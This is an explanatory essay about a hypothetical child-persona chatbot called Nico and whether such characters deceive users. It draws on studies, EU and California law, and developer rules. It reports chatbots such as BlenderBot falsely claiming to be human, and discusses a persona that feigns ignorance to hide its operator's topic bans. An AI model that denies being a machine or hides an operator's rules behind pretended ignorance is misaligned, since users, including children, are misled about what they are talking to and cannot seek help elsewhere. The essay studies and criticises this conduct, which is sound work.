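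In January 2021, researchers asked several systems whether they were human or machine, wording the question 100 ways. Amazon's Alexa confirmed that it wasn't human in 15 cases and Google Assistant in 35. Their other answers were mostly unclear, and they almost never claimed to be human. BlenderBot, Facebook's open-domain chatbot, claimed to be human 70 times and confirmed that it was a machine only 8 times, probably because it had learned from conversations between people, who are telling the truth when they say they aren't robots.

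The researchers then gave BlenderBot a persona that included the line "i am a chatbot that knows i am not a person". It now admitted to being a machine 43 times, but still denied it 28 times. In another 25 replies it contradicted itself, for example by saying it was human and then calling itself a chatbot.

These percentages don't show how often real users got a wrong answer, because the test gave rare wordings the same weight as common ones. BlenderBot was also a small model by today's standards, and current models follow instructions much better. But its persona included an instruction to admit that it was a machine, whereas Nico's describes him as a nine-year-old boy, which encourages the model to claim to be human.

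The operator can therefore handle this question outside the character, as with sexual messages. A classifier detects the question, and the program sends a fixed reply. The best classifier that Gros and colleagues trained detected about 94 per cent of the questions in a new set that people wrote for the purpose. It wrongly rejected some questions with high confidence, including "r u an machine" and "please tell me you are a person". A child might well write like that, so an operator with child users should include children's spelling in the training examples.

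Even people find some questions hard to classify. The researchers marked "if you are human, tell me your shoe size" as ambiguous. This question is especially risky for a character with a detailed stored back-story. If Nico's author has written an answer about his shoes, the program would find it and reply "Size two", which the user could take as proof that he is human.

Gros and colleagues also asked people what a good reply would be. The table shows average ratings from 96 people on a scale from 1 to 7.

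| Reply to "are you a robot?" | Appropriate | Trustworthy | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am human." | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| "Sorry, I don't know." | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| A whimsical remark about being like an aurora | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| "I am a chatbot." | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus what it is for | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

"I don't know", Nico's favourite deflection, did about as badly as the lie, so it would be a poor answer to this question, however well it suits a child. People also preferred a plain answer to Alexa's whimsical reply, so a joke in character isn't a good substitute either. The plain answer seemed friendlier when it also stated the chatbot's purpose. Nico could say, "I'm a chatbot playing a boy called Nico, and I'm here to tell you about the town."

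The raters saw the replies labeled "Chatbot", so they knew that "I am human" was false. A user who doesn't know this might find the same reply friendly and trustworthy until they learn the truth. The ratings therefore better indicate how people feel about being deceived than whether the deception would work.

### A human life that nobody questions

Many users never ask whether they are talking to a machine, so the 2022 study by Gros and colleagues looked at what they call implicit deception. This is when a chatbot says things that only a human could truthfully say, such as "that movie made me cry" or a remark about a daughter's favourite pizza.

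The researchers took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, most of them collections of text that developers use to train chatbots. People rated whether a machine could truthfully have given each reply. Some pictured a friendly humanoid robot and others a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker, but this made little difference to their ratings. After discarding careless responses, the researchers had 355 completed surveys.

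A machine could truthfully give nearly every reply in conversations about bookings and similar tasks, but it could not truthfully give about a third of BlenderBot's replies. The profile sentences behind Persona-Chat, the dataset that researchers used to teach chatbots to play a character, were the worst source. People judged about half of them impossible for a machine to say truthfully.

A whole profile is less likely to be true of a chatbot than a single sentence is. If each sentence in a five-sentence profile has an even chance of being something a chatbot could truthfully say, the chance that all five are is 1 in 32. (This assumes that the sentences are unrelated, which isn't quite true.) The chance is probably even lower for a child's profile. Nico, for example, is nine, goes to school, lives with his grandmother, swims and owns a tortoise, and a chatbot couldn't truthfully say any of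 this about itself.

But the study didn't measure whether anyone was deceived, since the participants knew the speaker was a machine. It offers some support for the argument from open fiction. People were uncomfortable with only about 30 per cent of the profile sentences, although they thought about half were impossible, so at least some false claims to a human life didn't bother them. Their reasons are hard to know, because the most common kind of explanation they gave for low ratings was too unclear to use. Adults who know they are talking to a machine seem to tolerate a fair amount of make-believe, but the researchers didn't collect opinions from children.

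### Whether children treat it as fiction

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots based on language models. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human.

Eight of the studies found that children held two views of a chatbot at once. A child might explain that people had programmed it and then ask whether it felt happy. Jayathilake and Ma compare this attitude to suspending disbelief, which is roughly what an audience does at a play. They don't think these children were confused about what was real. If that is right, most children can enjoy Nico as fiction.

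Not every friendly question is evidence of a false belief, since adults also ask chatbots what their favourite colour is.

Less reassuringly, children in 12 studies explained a chatbot's failures in human terms. They thought that a silent chatbot might be hungry, tired, scared or dead, and that one that gave a bad answer wasn't listening. A child who thinks like this might take a deflection personally. When Nico suddenly talks about swimming, a six-year-old may conclude that he is bored with her rather than suspect a filter, as an adult might.

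Some children in the reviewed studies recognised disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" and could predict them. Jayathilake and Ma found no report of this among children younger than about seven. Few of the studies included children that young, so researchers may not have looked. But an operator can't assume that a notice that works for a twelve-year-old also works for a five-year-old.

Children can also act on a fiction that they recognise. Some of the reviewed chatbots had child or teenage personas, such as Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision. Others played adolescents with worries of their own, because their designers wanted to encourage real teenagers to talk about theirs. A teenager may know that the chatbot is a program and still tell it real secrets in response to its invented troubles. Across the review, children told chatbots about family conflicts and even suicidal thoughts.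 The designers may have had good reasons, since talking can help, but an operator who gives Nico a sad story about his parents may prompt the same kind of disclosure without planning to.

Asking children whether they trust a chatbot doesn't show whether it has deceived them. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils aged about 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Pupils aged 10 to 13 made 34 hobby chatbots, 10 of which were intended to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had built one chatbot that gave false answers and one that gave true ones called both "pretty trustworthy", because they did what they were meant to do. By that standard, Nico is trustworthy if he plays his character well.

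One of the younger pupils reasoned differently. The class had made a chatbot of a character from a story they had shared, and this child said they couldn't trust him because he ate everyone's food at a picnic. The child may have been playing along, or may have judged the program by what the character did in the story. The researchers can't tell which, because they heard about it from a teacher and didn't interview the youngest pupils. An operator watching a six-year-old chat with Nico would also have trouble telling whether the child was playing along.

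### Hiding the operator's decision

Even a user who fully understands the fiction can be misled about why Nico won't answer. If a museum actor playing a Victorian stable boy tells a visitor he earns sixpence a week, nobody is deceived. But if the visitor asks whether the museum takes money from an oil company, and the actor stays in character and asks what an oil company is, the visitor can't tell whether he doesn't know or the museum has told him not to say. If the museum chose that reply to avoid the question, it has used the character to hide something.

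The wages are part of the story, but the museum's funding is real, and the same distinction applies to Nico. He can say anything his author likes about his own life, but his answers are no longer only fiction when a user asks about the world, or about what the chatbot can do and who decides that. Suppose a town council runs Nico and has blocked the subject of whether the library will close until after an election. If a resident asks about it and Nico says he doesn't know what a council is, the resident may reasonably conclude that the chatbot has no information on the subject.

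The harm varies a great deal. A user who doesn't get a chatbot's view of a presidential candidate loses almost nothing and can find many other views. The resident loses more, because the council is the obvious place to ask. Users who don't know there is a policy also can't complain about it.

The operator can fix most of this without ending the story. Nico's usual line is that he doesn't know about that stuff and has swimming tomorrow. The part about swimming changes the subject without making any claim about what the program knows. The operator can keep that part, drop the claim of ignorance, and add a short label under the message, such as "Nico doesn't discuss elections", so that the user knows there is a rule.

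A label draws attention to the subject being avoided, and some operators won't want that. An operator who objects for this reason is no longer relying on open fiction, because the character is useful to the operator only while users don't know about the policy.

A little evidence suggests that young people would accept a chatbot that is open about its limits. Pupils in the study by Ozturk and colleagues thought a chatbot that kept to subjects within its knowledge was more trustworthy than one that tried to answer everything. Pupils aged 14 to 18 also set their chatbots to be more open about their limits, at an average of 2.6 out of 3, compared with about 2.2 or 2.3 for younger pupils. The age groups attended different kinds of classes, so age may not be the reason. And the pupils were thinking about limits on a chatbot's knowledge, which are not quite the same as limits set by its operator.

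### A character that is openly a machine

An operator could avoid many of these problems by using an *openly artificial character*, which has a name, tastes and a fixed back-story like Nico's, but no human life events.

The Alexa Prize chatbot Athena at first talked as if she had a human body. *Let's Get Personal* reports that her designers paid people to write questions on subjects such as food and nature, along with answers for the chatbot to give, and the writers answered as humans would. Users quickly pointed out that Athena doesn't eat or go outside, and this could make a conversation break down. The designers then went through the answers to make sure that each was realistic for an Amazon Echo speaker. When the subject was food, Athena now reminded users that she could only eat electricity.

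Athena didn't become entirely honest. When asked its age, it said it liked to think of itself as "20 something". It also said it had always wanted to travel and that the Great Wall of China was at the top of its list. But as part of the same story, it said it wished it had "more of a body" so that it could do fun things at weekends, and a user who hears that is unlikely to picture a woman in her twenties.

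Nobody compared the old answers with the new ones, so we don't know how much the change helped. The designers ran experiments in which three-quarters of users got the questions and opinions and the rest didn't. The two groups gave almost the same ratings (3.71 and 3.78 out of 5 in the test of "would you rather" questions). Ratings were higher in conversations with at least two of these questions, but people who are enjoying themselves stay longer and so hear more of them. There is no sign that a machine's opinions put users off.

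An openly artificial Nico could keep much of what makes him useful, including fixed answers, harmless hobbies and a favourite subject to steer people towards. He could be new to the world and get things wrong, as Hans Christian Andersen's virtual double did when it hadn't yet remembered everything. He could also be kind without inventing a family. In the study by Gros and colleagues, people thought a machine could truthfully say about 90 per cent of a sympathetic listener's lines.

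He could keep one of the four lines by changing "My mum says I can't talk about that" to "The people who made me don't let me talk about that", which is true and still in character.

If the character were a robot instead of a child, he would lose his excuse for not knowing things. People expect a seven-year-old to be vague about abortion, but from a computer, "I don't know what that is" would sound like a fault or an evasion. Adults would also lose any restraint they feel in front of a child. And a robot attracts awkward questions of its own. Someone who meets one may well ask whether it will take their job, and because artificial intelligence is now a political subject, the robot can hardly claim never to have heard of it.

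Giving a character a back-story as a machine doesn't stop children from treating it as a person. Jayathilake and Ma found ten studies in which children attributed human qualities to chatbots that looked like emus, penguins, trees or a lagoon. They suggest that fluent conversation is enough to cause this, whatever the character looks like. Their review didn't measure the strength of the effect, so it doesn't show whether children humanise a lagoon as much as a boy. But an operator who replaces Nico with a robot still needs notices that children understand.

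### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and to tell them no later than the first interaction. The requirement doesn't apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The law firm William Fry notes that this exception is narrow under the guidelines, so a cartoon face may not be enough to qualify.

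The European Commission suggests combining a greeting that mentions AI with a label that stays on the screen, preferably near the box where people type. For voice systems, it suggests a spoken statement at the start, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. If a chatbot may interact with children, including because it is open to the general public and children are likely to come across it, the notice must be child-friendly and easy to understand. Nico would need wording such as "Nico is a computer program, not a real boy", because most nine-year-olds would not understand "powered by a large language model".

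Simple rule-based automatic replies fall outside the Act, so a version of Nico that used only hand-written patterns might not need a notice under Article 50. A version that mixed stored lines with generated ones would need a notice for the generated lines. Labelling only those lines would confuse users, and it is simpler to label everything the character says. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

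Article 50 concerns whether users know they are talking to an AI. A provider could clearly label Nico as an AI and still have him use his mother as an excuse to change the subject whenever someone mentioned the mayor. The guidelines say that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful in other respects, so rules on manipulation or consumer protection might still apply.

California has a narrower law from 2018. As Gros and colleagues summarise it, a bot may not mislead people about its artificial identity to make a sale or influence a vote. Nico's operator could be breaking this law if Nico pretended to be a real boy while recommending a toy shop, but the law probably wouldn't apply if he were only talking about his tortoise.

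A second California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The state passed it in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them that it isn't human and tell them to take a break, at least every three hours of continuous use. Repeated reminders work better than a single banner for children who forget the notice, though a child could still hear much of Nico's back-story between reminders.

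### What the model's developer allows

An operator who rents a language model also has to follow its developer's rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the company's model, Claude, should avoid deceptive actions while being helpful. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi quotes a more specific rule that Claude must never deny being an AI "to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona.

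This rules out "No, I'm a real boy" as an answer to a sincere question, whatever the operator's instructions say. The word "sincerely" allows that answer when a child is playing Pinocchio, but the model has to judge whether the question is sincere. A fixed out-of-character reply is safer because the model could misjudge a question late in a long conversation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises that people should be able to see "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour. Pretending not to know what an election was, to avoid the subject, would be hard for ChatGPT to reconcile with that promise. But OpenAI makes the promise for its own consumer products, not on behalf of a separate company that builds Nico on an OpenAI model, and it lets developers customise a model's behaviour within the limits it sets for everyone.

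Anthropic's constitution comes closer to addressing feigned ignorance. It says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. This applies whatever the operator's instructions. Nico could follow this rule in his own voice by saying "I'm not allowed to talk about that," but "I don't know what that is" would break it, because it hides that he has been told to avoid the topic.
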